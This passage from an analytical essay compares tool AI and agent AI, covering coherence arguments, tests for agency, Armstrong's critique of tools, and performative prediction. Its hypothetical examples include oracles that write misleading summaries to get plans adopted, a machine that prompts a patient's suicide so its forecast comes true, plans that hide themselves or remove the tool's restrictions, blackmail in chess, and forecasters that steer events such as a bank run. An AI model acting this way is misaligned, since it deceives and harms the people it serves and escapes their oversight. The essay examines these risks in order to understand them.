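Thornley objected that no theorem establishes the first step. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't mention losses or exploitation, and neither do two similar results, one by the statistician Leonard Savage and the other by Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey. "Dutch book" arguments do involve guaranteed losses, but they constrain only a system's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem does involve dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

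Thornley doubted the completeness axiom most. Suppose a woman has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. If she still has no preference, she has what Thornley called a preferential gap, and her preferences are incomplete. Someone might try to exploit this by getting her to swap the egg and a dollar for the album, and then the album for the egg alone, leaving her a dollar poorer.

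But she can protect herself by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. She takes the album and then refuses to trade it for the egg alone. This doesn't go against any of her preferences, since she never preferred the egg to the album. Thornley argued that this policy protects against every money pump aimed at incomplete preferences, as long as her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which trades are coming, and she can plan ahead.

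According to *Superintelligence isn't Approximated by a Rational Agent*, Yudkowsky asked Thornley for an example of something an agent actually does that is incoherent but not dominated. The woman with the album can provide one through her choices on two days. On Monday she swaps the egg and the dollar for the album, then refuses to swap the album for the egg alone. On Tuesday she starts with the album and swaps it for the egg alone. If we score the three outcomes, Tuesday's swap requires the egg alone to score at least as high as the album, and Monday's requires the album to score at least as high as the egg with the dollar. But she always prefers the egg with the dollar to the egg alone, so no set of scores fits, even though she never ends up with something worse than an option she could have had. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* notes that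 a function that rates whole histories can fit any behaviour, so one would still fit hers.

Shah replied to Thornley in the comments that "there are no coherence theorems" went too far, and proved a small one himself. If a system puts a price on every switch from one state of the world to another, and nobody can pump money out of it, then its preferences can't be circular like the traveller's. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that a system can avoid circular preferences without having a utility function. By the end they agreed on the substance, including that the case for AI risk needs a separate argument that a machine will have goals.

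Others still find the coherence argument partly convincing. *Why Not Subagents?* opens by describing a market whose traders each maximise a utility function. Nobody can exploit the market, although its preferences have gaps and it doesn't maximise a utility function. The counterargument is that the traders would make contracts with one another until the market did maximise one. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, rejects Shah's conclusion and argues that coherence still pushes systems toward having goals. This is more plausible than the claim that coherence logically requires goals, but it matters what the push acts on.

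A money pump needs somebody to run it, as Shah pointed out, and a victim with something to lose. Karnofsky's program owns nothing and makes no trades. Suppose a bug in a route planner makes it prefer the toll road to the inland road, the inland road to the coast road, and the coast road to the toll road. A driver who asks for advice at every junction might pay the toll, turn back and pay it again. Only the driver loses money, and the developers fix the bug because drivers complain. The complaints lead to a consistent ranking of routes, which Karnofsky's sketch already has because it gives each action a single number. They do nothing to make the planner choose what to display based on how drivers will act after reading it.

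An oracle that picks pages for the ratings they will get is different, since inconsistent choices could lower its ratings. But it already has a goal. The argument is about how such a machine would pursue that goal, and it gives no reason to think that a machine without a goal would acquire one. A program that never trades might still finish late if it keeps moving processor time from one part of a problem to another and back, so even a pure calculation benefits from consistent priorities about its own work.

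### Would the output change if its effects changed?

A better way to separate the designs is to ask what each would do if its outputs had different effects. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) roughly defines an agent as a system that would then act differently. If a rock happens to be the right size to block a pipe, its "behaviour" perfectly fits the goal of stopping the water. But the rock would be the same size if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

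Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse can step left or right, but there is ice on the floor, so it moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse steps right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

and if it steps left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose an experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left instead and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. A mouse that is after the cheese starts stepping left. It would also step left if the cheese stayed on the right but the ice got so bad that it usually slipped the wrong way.

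Kenton and colleagues turn this into a procedure. The experimenter changes one rule of the environment at a time and records whether the mouse's rule for choosing a direction changes. The experimenter can also make the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. The mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, which shows that it valued its position only as a way to get cheese. Finally, the experimenter can cut the mouse's choice off from everything it affects. If the mouse still adjusts to where the cheese is, it can't have been adjusting because of what its steps would achieve.

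Suppose a calculator's user replaces the battery whenever the display shows a wrong digit. An ordinary calculator still shows 12 for 7 + 5. A second calculator picks each display to maximise the number of correct sums it will show over its lifetime. It has power for 100 more sums, and a new battery would last for 10,000. Once it learns what the user does, it shows a wrong digit, because giving up one correct sum gains it thousands. Karnofsky's tool behaves like the ordinary calculator, as long as it has a fixed display routine and no step that scores what appears on the screen.

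However, the battery test can miss a utility-driven oracle. A calculator whose objective covers only one question gets no credit for later sums, so it would also show 12. To detect its goal, testers have to change an effect that its objective covers. For example, if the city's engineers start to prefer dense pages and the bridge oracle learns of this, it switches to the page that recommends the 90-year bridge, while the tool's list stays the same.

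A route planner is harder to classify because its display responds to some changes in the world. When it receives data about a road closure, it shows another route, which looks like adapting to the effects of its advice. We can distinguish the planner from the oracle by hiding their displays from readers. The planner still responds to the closure, but an oracle that has been informed that nobody will see its page has no reason to respond to the engineers' tastes, since every page would get the same rating. By Kenton and colleagues' criterion, the oracle's display is therefore a decision and the planner's isn't.

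The test works only if testers include the system's goal, or some step towards it, among the things they track. They must also be able to change the world so that a different output would serve the goal better, and the system must be able to detect the change. The proof that the procedure identifies every agent correctly also assumes that agents always choose the best available option and always break ties in the same way. An oracle that chooses badly might therefore pass for a tool, and so might a capable one if testers didn't think to track the effect it was aiming for.

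It also matters whether retraining counts as adapting. If somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat doesn't change its behaviour, so it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues say the thermostat and the process that created it together form an agent. They treat reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, the same way. The finished system usually doesn't adapt, because its policy is frozen, but the training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment. They think that a test for goal-directed behaviour should often include the process that created the system.

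By that standard, even a calculator is part of an agent. A manufacturer that profited from selling batteries might redesign it to show false low-battery warnings. So to tell a tool from an oracle, we have to ask which of the program's effects lead its makers to change it. Developers who retrain a planner when its estimated travel times turn out wrong are selecting for accurate predictions. But if they retrain it when users give its displays low ratings, they are selecting displays for their effect on users, even if the finished program contains no model of a user.

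### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no verdict with a number. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it does. A researcher first picks a candidate goal. For each level of success that a system could reach, the researcher works out the most random behaviour that would reach it, so that the model assumes as little as possible beyond the goal. The score, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), measures how much better the best of these models predicts the system than chance does. For a single choice among *n* options, it is

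$$\text{MEG} = \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi(d) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

Here *d* is the option the system chose, and π(*d*) is the probability a model gave to it. In a version of the mouse example without ice, a mouse that goes toward the cheese 80% of the time gets −0.50 from the best model and −0.69 from chance, so its score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible with two options.

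If we treat the calculator's display as a choice between a correct and a wrong answer, the calculator also scores 0.69 for the goal of showing correct sums. It gets this score because the formula compares the goal with random guessing rather than with the simpler hypothesis that the calculator adds, which predicts the display equally well. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a machine selects its outputs for their effects.

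The lifetime-maximising calculator gets the same 0.69 as long as wrong digits have no benefit. If wrong digits bring a new battery, the two machines do opposite things, but the basic formula still gives both 0.69 for the goal of many correct sums. By this formula, a system that reliably does the worst thing for a goal counts as just as goal-directed as one that reliably does the best. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that researchers who dislike this can make the score negative for systems that do worse than chance. The ordinary calculator would then get −0.69, while the lifetime-maximising one would keep its 0.69.

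MacDermott and colleagues also prove that a system scores zero for any goal it can't affect. If nobody reads the list of bridges, the tool that produces it scores zero for the goal of long-lived bridges. If the city always builds the first bridge on the list, the same tool, with the same code, scores log 3, or about 1.10, the maximum for three options. A machine that built the best bridge itself would get the same score, so the score measures what the tool and the city do together and doesn't show which of them has the goal. Cutting the display off from its readers would show this, because the tool would go on ranking the 90-year bridge first even though the list no longer affected what was built.

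Researchers often don't know which goal to test. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that might be influencing its users' preferences in some unknown way. For such cases, they extend the measure to search a class of utility functions for the one that best predicts the system's behaviour. If that class contains functions like Shah's, which reward a system for doing whatever it does, every system with predictable behaviour gets the maximum score. The result therefore depends on which functions the researchers allow.

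*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds conceptual and technical problems with this measure and with methods that look for goals in a model's internal states, and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. That may be true of a single score for how goal-directed a system is, since somebody has to choose the candidate goals. But researchers who disagree about that choice can still run the battery test and agree on which digit the calculator showed.

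## A list of plans that its readers will act on

People ask for a list of plans because they intend to carry one out, whereas few people make a decision because of what a calculator shows. Stuart Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* examines this case. He imagined people asking a superintelligent tool, with no objectives except those they give it, to prevent human suffering.

In the hopeful version, the tool lists two plans. One kills everybody, since dead people don't suffer, and the other cures all diseases and makes everyone young and immortal. An agent would kill everybody, but people reading the list would choose the cure.

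Armstrong expected a much longer list. It might begin with plans to kill everyone with engineered plagues, then nuclear weapons, then nanobots. Plans to lobotomise everyone would come further down, followed by plans that kill some people, lobotomise others and cure the rest. An acceptable plan might not appear at all. The dreadful plans rank high because the standard covers only suffering, so a plan loses no points for ending lives. Armstrong thought even this list would be useful, because developers could see what they had left out, correct the standard and ask again. After a few rounds, an acceptable plan might get near the top. But this only works if people understand the plans and can read them safely.

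### What counts as a good summary

The plans are hard to understand because a plan's text rarely includes its result. Armstrong expected instructions such as funding a particular laboratory, emailing a politician or, most likely, typing a sequence of commands. Nobody could tell from the commands whether they would lead to a cure or a plague, so readers would depend on the program's summary. Karnofsky had left that summary to a reporting step.

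In Armstrong's account, a good summary is reasonably accurate, leaves out irrelevant detail and doesn't seduce people into adopting the plan. Someone outside the universe who saw the whole future would agree with it. This description is hard to turn into a rule that a program can follow. Suppose the designers ask for summaries that people in the future will agree were good. Depending on how they define agreement, the top plan might be to kill all humans, with the summary "cure all humans", since nobody would be left to object. Another possible top plan would turn the tool into an agent that takes over the world and rewires people's minds until they agree.

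The designers could instead ignore reactions and define a good summary objectively, for example as a forecast of deaths, illness and income. Armstrong thought that anything missing from such a definition, like autonomy or friendship between equals, would be "ruthlessly suppressed". That is a little misleading, since a fixed routine that omits autonomy from its summaries doesn't suppress it. But if the standard for ranking plans also omits autonomy, the tool may recommend a plan that gives it up, and the summary won't show the loss, just as the traffic page lists only deaths and costs.

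Armstrong concluded that a tool's designers would have to get the criteria for summaries right, just as an agent's designers would have to get its utility function right. The designers also can't use a tool to find the criteria. They could have it write ten summaries of a plan, but they could pick the most accurate one only if they already knew what the plan would do. Practice on toy problems wouldn't guarantee accurate summaries of a plan that changes the whole future of humanity. Armstrong thought people could do little better than spot checks, which he considered a weak safeguard.

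He said that the ability to summarise was almost the whole problem. That seems too strong for something like a bridge design, because engineers can check the load calculations themselves. The claim is more convincing for a page of commands that nobody can follow.

Some commenters thought Armstrong had assumed an opaque machine. One suggested recording its reasoning and, if that became too fast or complex to follow, using a chain of weaker AIs in which each monitors a more capable one. Another gave the example of Bayesian spam filters, whose method people understand even if they can't interpret every number inside. Someone replied that most machine learning is harder to follow. A support vector machine, for instance, may separate spam from other email with a boundary in a space of infinitely many dimensions. A readable planner would help, because people could compare each summary with the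 calculation behind it. A chain of monitors would help less, since people would still depend on a summary from the last one.

### Two scores for the same plans

A smaller case shows when an AI benefits from a misleading summary. A hospital board asks an AI to reduce patients' pain, and the AI rates each plan from 0 to 100 by how much pain it would remove. Plan A is to keep patients sedated for most of the day, which is worth 100 if the hospital carries it out. Plan B is to hire more pain specialists, which is worth 60. A plan the board rejects is worth 0.

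The board cares a great deal about patients being awake, but the AI's standard doesn't include this. If the board reads an honest summary of A, there is a 5% chance that it will adopt the plan. For B, the chance is 80%. A misleading summary of A, with a promise of continuous pain relief for every patient and no mention of sedation, would raise A's chance to 90%.

The if-carried-out score is just the value of the plan. The if-shown score also takes account of the board:

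$$\text{if-shown score} = \Pr(\text{board adopts the plan} \mid \text{summary}) \times \text{value if carried out}$$

| What the board reads | If-carried-out score | Chance of adoption | If-shown score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, honest summary | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| Plan B, honest summary | 60 | 80% | 48 |
| Plan A, misleading summary | 100 | 90% | 90 |

A program that ranks by the if-carried-out score puts A above B, and the wording of the summaries doesn't affect either number. A machine that maximises the if-shown score displays A with the misleading summary. If it could write only honest summaries, it would display B.

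Only the if-shown rule rewards deception, but the if-carried-out rule still ranks a bad plan first. The board is fairly safe as long as the list mentions the sedation, because it will probably reject A and read on to B. If the display routine has no line for hours awake, the board gets the misleading summary by accident, and the effect on patients is the same as if the program had picked the routine to influence the board.

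The two machines also respond differently to checks. Suppose a doctor reviews each summary and catches the missing sedation half the time, which cuts the chance of adoption from 90% to 45%. The misleading summary now has an if-shown score of 45, so the machine instead displays an honest summary of B, which scores 48, and the doctor has no lie to catch. But if the machine finds a misleading wording that gets past this doctor often enough to raise the chance of adoption above 48%, it will display that instead.

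A commenter on *Tools versus agents* noted that a machine that takes its readers into account might make its plans seductive, but might also leave "kill all humans" off the list, since no operator would accept that plan.

### Reporting a plan and promoting it

Armstrong wrote that a tool would be "driven to trick us". A commenter on *Tools versus agents* replied that a tool only has to report correctly which plans give P its highest values, and doesn't try to produce output that maximises P. In the hospital, the tool's report that A would score 100 is still correct if the board throws the list away.

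Another commenter answered that this depends on what P measures. If P covers how operators respond to seeing a plan, the plan's value depends partly on the effects of displaying it, and the tool is again choosing its output for those effects. The defender tried to restate Armstrong's version using a bridge as the example. The AI would pick its list so that, if the operators read it and selected one of the plans, they would probably end up with a sturdy bridge.

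The rejoinder is right, although P can include some human reactions without causing this problem. If P measures patients' satisfaction after treatment, they are reacting to the treatment, so the program can predict P without considering its own list. The list does affect P if P measures how satisfied the board is with what it reads, and even a fixed and truthful display routine doesn't prevent the problem. Suppose the routine always prints pain, cost and length of stay. The program can't change those three lines, but it can choose the plan, and the board will be most pleased with plans whose drawbacks those lines leave out. Plan A therefore does well even though every statement on the page is true.

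The second commenter also thought that leaving the operators' responses out of P might make a good plan harder to define, because consequences are a natural measure of a plan's quality. But P can include the consequences of carrying out a plan without including the consequences of displaying it, as the hospital's if-carried-out score does.

Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky contains a grimmer case, adapted from a reader's comment. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine answers that there isn't one, that the patient will soon die whatever happens, and that this report is 99.999% reliable. It has predicted that the patient will respond by committing suicide, which would get rid of the disease at no cost and make the report accurate.

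The standard is partly at fault, because it treats a dead patient as cured. A program that ranked treatments by the same standard might also put death first, but it would list death as a treatment, and the patient could refuse. The machine in the example scores its message by what the patient will do after reading it. Requiring an accurate message doesn't help, because the patient makes the forecast true by acting on it. Yudkowsky expected other requirements to fail in other ways, though he didn't claim that any particular failure was certain. If the machine scored only how good the outcome was, it might make false predictions that led people to a good outcome, and if it scored happiness, it would tend to persuade people to take drugs.

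### Plans that people won't stop

Armstrong found one advantage that tools have over agents. An agent could easily start on a plan to kill Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude, and so on. According to Armstrong, a tool couldn't propose this plan, because the people carrying it out would get suspicious after a death or two and stop, so it wouldn't achieve anything. But he also pointed out that, by the same reasoning, a tool proposes only plans that people won't abandon in time, either because they never want to stop or because they realise too late that they should.

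Armstrong's argument applies only to tools whose scores assume only that people start a plan. If the score assumes that people complete every step, the plan that begins with Abdul can score very well, and everyone can see it on the list. The hospital's board might want the first kind of score, because it wants to know what will really happen if it adopts A. Suppose there is a 70% chance that families complain and the board abandons the sedation before it does any good. A's score then drops from 100 to 30, and B moves to the top with 60.

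A version of A that also bans visitors would still keep most of its 100 points, because the families wouldn't find out. A score that counts the chance that people will stop a plan therefore rewards plans that include concealment, even if the program gains nothing from how it describes them to the board.

Plans that nobody would ever adopt cause a technical problem. We can write the if-carried-out score of a plan *a* as an average over the cases in which people carry it out:

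$$\mathbb{E}[P \mid a] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[P \cdot 1_a]}{\Pr(a)}$$

Here 1ₐ equals 1 if people carry out the plan and 0 if they don't. If the program is certain that they won't, the fraction is zero over zero and the plan has no score. Armstrong warned that the AI could then give such plans random descriptions and properties. A very small probability also causes trouble. If the board would adopt sedation only during an epidemic, the formula gives its value during an epidemic, which isn't what the board asked about. A common remedy is to calculate what would happen if something outside the model made people carry out the plan, whatever their reasons. One commenter noted that agents need to solve this problem too. A reply generally agreed, but suggested that printing plans nobody will adopt might carry some risks that considering them doesn't.

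Armstrong's argument about resources assumes much less about the machine. A good plan uses every available resource, including the tool itself. High-scoring plans are therefore likely to include steps such as building another AI with particular motives or removing the tool's own restrictions. Plans that bring people back to the tool for more advice will also tend to outrank plans that don't. In the hospital, a plan in which the AI adjusts every dose each hour might remove more pain than one in which a nurse does it twice a day. If so, a tool that reported the scores correctly would rank the AI's plan first, even if it had no wish for control.

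Armstrong judged a tool only slightly safer than a free agent and preferred to study oracles. A commenter objected that an oracle that can tell people which actions to take is the kind of tool Armstrong had described. Another suggested that the main difference was in people's attitudes, since they already knew that oracles were dangerous and could think about precautions, whereas Karnofsky had presented tools as safe by definition.

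### The danger in the plan itself

In September 2021, Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who was more optimistic about making AI safe, discussed whether it matters that a planner has no goals. Ngo suggested a system that plans much better than any human but only writes its plans down for people to read. Yudkowsky asked what criterion it would use to select the plans, and he didn't see how human readers made such a system safer. If a superintelligence designs microscopic machines and encodes them as DNA strings, a laboratory will build the same machines whether the system sends the strings itself or people read them and retype them into an email.

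Ngo compared the planner to the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight. The visual cortex recognises objects without choosing them for their consequences, and he suggested that a planner might produce plans in a similar way. He expected Yudkowsky to reply that developers would train the planner on people's feedback and get plans that people like instead of good ones. Yudkowsky answered that even if developers avoided this and got exactly what they wanted, the system would still print plans that lead to high-scoring outcomes when people follow them. He thought the kind of system didn't matter because the task itself is about consequences.

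He illustrated this with a malfunctioning time machine that has no mind and emits whatever outputs will lead to the most paperclips. If those outputs would also kill its operators, it still emits them. The danger comes from how paperclips can be made and would exist even if nothing wanted paperclips.

This is a good reason not to trust a plan just because its source has no goals. Plan A sedates the hospital's patients no matter which score was used to select it. But the if-shown machine has also searched for a description that the board will accept, so its plan is harder to judge.

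Ngo then described a planner that takes a goal and a situation, real or imaginary, and produces a plan. Yudkowsky agreed that the design was coherent and would be noticeably less dangerous. He doubted that training would reliably produce it, since a system trained on imaginary situations might also have goals about real ones. An output that would kill its operators in an imaginary situation might then kill them in reality. And giving the planner a description of the actual world would be enough to turn it into the dangerous planner he had been worried about. Nate Soares, who moderated the conversation, expected some readers to object that describing a plan is different from executing it. Yudkowsky agreed, but said that one line of code could turn a system that describes plans into one that executes them.

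Ngo's planner is very close to Karnofsky's program, so when Yudkowsky called the design coherent, he accepted that a machine could plan this way without trying to steer the real world, though he still thought the design was dangerous.

Yudkowsky argued that the danger depends on how hard the plan is to find. A one-line program that tells Ngo to go and save the world is safe, but it doesn't help. To find a plan that people couldn't have found themselves, a system has to understand many complicated things and search for ways to change them. Ngo asked whether training could make a system spend 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that 1% would be lethal if the system was designing microscopic machines. If the design takes the equivalent of 10,000 hours of human thought, for example, 1% leaves 100 hours for working out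 how to deceive the operators. He thought the share would have to be so small that the system never completed a thought about killing them.

Ngo also suggested letting the planner give only a short, high-level description of each plan. This would leave less room for harmful details, but it wouldn't work for something like a DNA sequence, where the details are the answer. He proposed that researchers compare how much extra reward a system gets from modelling people with how much it gets from becoming better at engineering. If modelling people adds little, training would do little to encourage that ability. Yudkowsky answered that evolution selected our ancestors for making stone tools and outwitting each other, and the same abilities later let humans build nuclear power plants, which evolution had never selected for.

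### A model that suggests an agent

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (Veedrac, 2022) makes the case with a story about a text-predicting language model that has no wants and no memory, and can do only about ten seconds' worth of human thinking at a time. Its user needs a lot of paperclips by tomorrow. The model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model prints a short script that prompts it for a list of ideas, then for code to implement each one, and runs whatever code the model returns.

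The model prints the script because the script is a good answer to the question, without any wish to become an agent. But the script is an agent in a simple sense, since it has a goal and tries out actions to reach it. The user reads the code and decides not to run it. If the user had run it, Veedrac writes, the script might have crashed or placed a lot of online orders. In the worst case, it would have started many programs that spread across the local computers, improved one another and eventually killed everyone, although the model they all relied on was no smarter than before. If the user forbids the model to call itself, the model can suggest calling a different one.

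The story is fiction, so it isn't evidence that a real model would suggest such a script or that the script would work so well, but it does explain how a program that isn't an agent could recommend one. The user stays safe by reading a few lines of code and seeing what they do. Unlike an oracle whose utility rose with every paperclip, the model in the story has no reason to make the script look harmless. Veedrac accepts part of this point, writing that it is easier to hold back from dangerous plans when there is no agent to carry them out.

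### How many of the plans are bad?

The forum dialogue *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (2022) is Raemon's partly fictional version of a conversation with John Wentworth. Wentworth's character imagines a list of all possible plans to cure cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. Most of the plans that might work involve acquiring resources, because resources help with almost any goal. Human values are complicated, so most ways of acquiring resources violate at least some of them. The list has this problem before any agent chooses or acts on a plan.

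A rough calculation shows why careful reading might not be enough. Suppose an acceptable plan has to respect ten different values, and each value independently rules out half of the plans that would work. Then only one working plan in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, is acceptable. A reader goes through them in order, always approves an acceptable plan and mistakenly approves 1% of the others. The probability that the first plan she approves is acceptable is about

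$$\frac{1}{1 + 1{,}023 \times 0.01} \approx 0.09$$

She recognises 99% of the bad plans but still ends up with a bad one about 91% of the time, even though nothing has tried to deceive her.

This result depends almost entirely on the share of acceptable plans, and no real program lists every possible plan. If the search started from treatments that doctors already use, and half of the candidates were acceptable, the same reader would choose an acceptable plan 99% of the time. Raemon's character wonders whether developers could train the oracle to print only reasonable-seeming plans, but isn't sure this would help, since the remaining bad plans might be deceptive. In the calculation, such training would raise the share of acceptable plans but also the reader's 1% error rate.

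Ngo replied in the comments that the same argument could be made about any task, such as beating a chess grandmaster, proving the Riemann hypothesis (an unsolved problem in mathematics), founding a billion-dollar company or taking over the galaxy. The argument clearly fails for chess, and he conceded that it works for the galaxy. He asked why curing cancer should be more like taking over the galaxy than like winning at chess. One commenter suggested that a task is safer if it is easy and isolated from the real world. Ngo thought this made sense but didn't explain why danger should begin at the difficulty of curing cancer rather than at half or ten times that difficulty.

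Another commenter argued that even asking an oracle how to win at chess could be dangerous. An oracle that looks for the plan most likely to win might tell its user to ask the grandmaster about his trip to Madrid. The grandmaster would take this as a threat to reveal an affair and lose on purpose. Ngo agreed that highly agentic systems would do such tasks better, but he thought less agentic ones could still do them very well. He expected machines to beat us at many intellectual tasks while being much less agentic than we are, because evolution strongly shaped humans to be agentic. According to Ngo, Yudkowsky thinks intelligence and agency are much more closely linked.

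A chess program that considers only legal moves can't suggest blackmail, but if its list also included everything the player could say, the same scoring rule could rank blackmail first. Likewise, a program for curing cancer could rank molecules by how well they kill tumour cells, or rank everything a government might do. Neither version needs a goal, but only the second could recommend seizing power.

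## A forecaster whose forecasts change the outcome

An AI that states probabilities without recommending anything may still have the problems of one that ranks plans, because people act on forecasts and their actions can change the event being forecast. Whether the AI steers events depends on how it uses its own accuracy score.

Designers usually score forecasts with a proper scoring rule, which gives a forecaster its best expected score when it reports the probability it really believes. The rule is strictly proper if every other report does worse. A common example charges the Brier loss, (*f* − *y*)², where *f* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the real probability is *p*, the expected loss has two parts, as Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*,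 point out:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[(f-Y)^2] = (p-f)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The first part of the expected loss is the forecaster's error, and the second is the unpredictability of the event. If the chance of rain is 70%, a forecast of 70% has an expected loss of 0.21, while a forecast of 90% has 0.25. The forecaster can't reduce the 0.21, because rain doesn't respond to forecasts. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, made this assumption explicit in 1956 when he wrote that proper scoring rules work if nobody involved can influence the event.

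### Two accurate forecasts of a bank run

Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI's forecast of whether depositors will rush to withdraw their money from a bank. If the forecast is 50% or more, readers panic and a run follows with probability 99%. If it is lower, the probability of a run is 2%. A forecast is self-consistent, or a fixed point, if it equals the probability that results from publishing it. Here 99% and 2% are both self-consistent.

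| Published forecast | Real chance of a run | Error | Unpredictability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| 60% | 99% | 0.1521 | 0.0099 | 0.1620 |
| 2% | 2% | 0 | 0.0196 | 0.0196 |

A forecaster that picks the output with the lowest expected loss announces the run. It gains nothing from the bank's failure itself. If the calm outcome were slightly more predictable, with a 0.5% chance of a run, the expected loss from forecasting calm would be about 0.005, and the same forecaster would announce calm. The loss doesn't include the depositors' savings, so a tiny difference in predictability determines whether they lose them. Requiring accuracy doesn't help, because the 99% forecast of a run is accurate. Limiting the objective to one question doesn't help either, because the forecaster gets all its credit from this one forecast.

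Another forecaster might estimate the chance of a run and report its estimate, without comparing what would happen after different reports. Once it reaches 99% or 2%, it has no error to correct. Its procedure determines which one it reports. It will probably arrive at 2% if it starts from the bank's calm history, but it may arrive at 99% if it starts from a rumour of panic.

The difference is again in what comes after the bar:

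$$f_{\text{best}} = \underset{f}{\arg\min}\ \mathbb{E}\,[(f-Y)^2 \mid \text{publish } f]$$

$$f_{\text{stable}} = \underset{f}{\arg\min}\ \mathbb{E}\,[(f-Y)^2 \mid \text{publish } f_{\text{stable}}]$$

The first line scores each candidate *f* with its own effect on readers included, so this is an if-shown score and the machine is a utility-driven oracle. In the second line, the readers' reaction is held fixed during the search for the most accurate number. A machine that follows the second line can still start a bank run, but it doesn't choose 99% in order to make the outcome easier to predict.

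The two forecasters respond differently when the effects of the forecast change. Suppose better deposit insurance lowers the chance of a run after an alarming forecast from 99% to 97%. The loss for announcing a run rises to 0.0291, so the first forecaster switches to forecasting 2%. If the second forecaster was forecasting 99%, it just moves to 97%.

A good track record doesn't show whether a forecaster is only predicting events or also shaping them. According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), a predictor can actively shape its data and still make predictions that are computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes. The newspaper's readers would see that the runs the AI announced nearly always happened, and might trust it more.

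### Retraining until the forecast holds still

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave this subject its standard mathematical form. A prediction is performative if it influences its target. For example, a bank that predicts that a borrower will default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest expected loss when each model is scored on the data it produces. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that this model produces. These definitions match the two lines above.

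One of their examples is a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. In a version with illustrative numbers, the coin lands heads 74% of the time if the forecast is 50%, and each ten points added to the forecast adds two points to the real chance. The stable forecast is 80%, because publishing it makes the real chance 80%. A forecast of 90% makes the real chance 82%. The forecaster accepts this eight-point error because the coin becomes more predictable, which lowers the expected loss from 0.160 to 0.154.

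Ordinary retraining leads to the stable forecast. If developers start with a forecast of 50%, they observe heads 74% of the time and change the forecast to 74%. That raises the real chance to 78.8%, and changing the forecast to match raises it to 79.76%. Each round removes four fifths of the remaining gap. The developers only correct each version's errors and don't have to search for a self-consistent forecast.

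Perdomo and colleagues proved when this works. They assume that the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward at a rate of at least γ, and smooth, meaning that its slope changes no faster than a rate β. They also assume that a change of one unit in the model's settings shifts the distribution of data by at most ε. If

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

then repeated retraining converges to a single stable model. For squared loss on one number, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is that moving the forecast by one point must move the outcome by less than one. The coin satisfies this easily, with ε = 0.2. If any of the assumptions fails, retraining can fail to converge. The bank run violates the sensitivity condition because the chance of a run jumps by 97 points when the forecast crosses 50%. Retraining still settles down there, but at a place that depends on where it starts.

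Some situations have no stable forecast. In another of their examples, the event always happens if the forecast is below ½ and never happens otherwise, as when people heed a warning. Repeated retraining then makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0 forever. A forecast of ½ has the lowest expected loss, even though publishing it makes the real probability 0.

Perdomo and colleagues also proved that, if the loss is again strongly convex, stable and optimal models lie within 2*L*ε/γ of each other, where *L* limits how fast the loss changes with the data. This gap is small for a forecaster with little influence, but the bound doesn't help much with the bank, where one extra point in a forecast can cause a panic. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) still says that, in general, neither stability nor optimality implies the other.

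### When the best score goes to a false forecast

The forecaster that announced the bank run was at least accurate. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that this was unusual. In their own version of a bank run, the real chance after a forecast *f* is

$$f - \tfrac{3}{2}\left(f-\tfrac{1}{10}\right)\left(f-\tfrac{3}{5}\right)\left(f-\tfrac{9}{10}\right)$$

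The self-consistent forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%. But the forecaster gets the lowest expected Brier loss by forecasting 100%, which makes the actual chance of a run 94.6%. The expected loss is then 0.054, compared with 0.09 for a forecast of 90%. The forecaster exaggerates because each extra percentage point frightens a few more depositors and makes the run more certain. In the simpler example, exaggerating doesn't reduce the loss, because the chance of a run stays at 99% whether the forecast is 51% or 100%.

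"Incentivizing Honest Performative Predictions with Proper Scoring Rules" proves that exaggeration is the normal case. For any strictly proper scoring rule, there is a situation with exactly one self-consistent forecast in which some other forecast scores better. A second result assumes that readers respond to forecasts according to a random smooth function, drawn so that any exact value or slope has probability zero. If the scoring rule is also smooth, then with probability 1 no self-consistent forecast strictly between 0 and 1 gets the best score.

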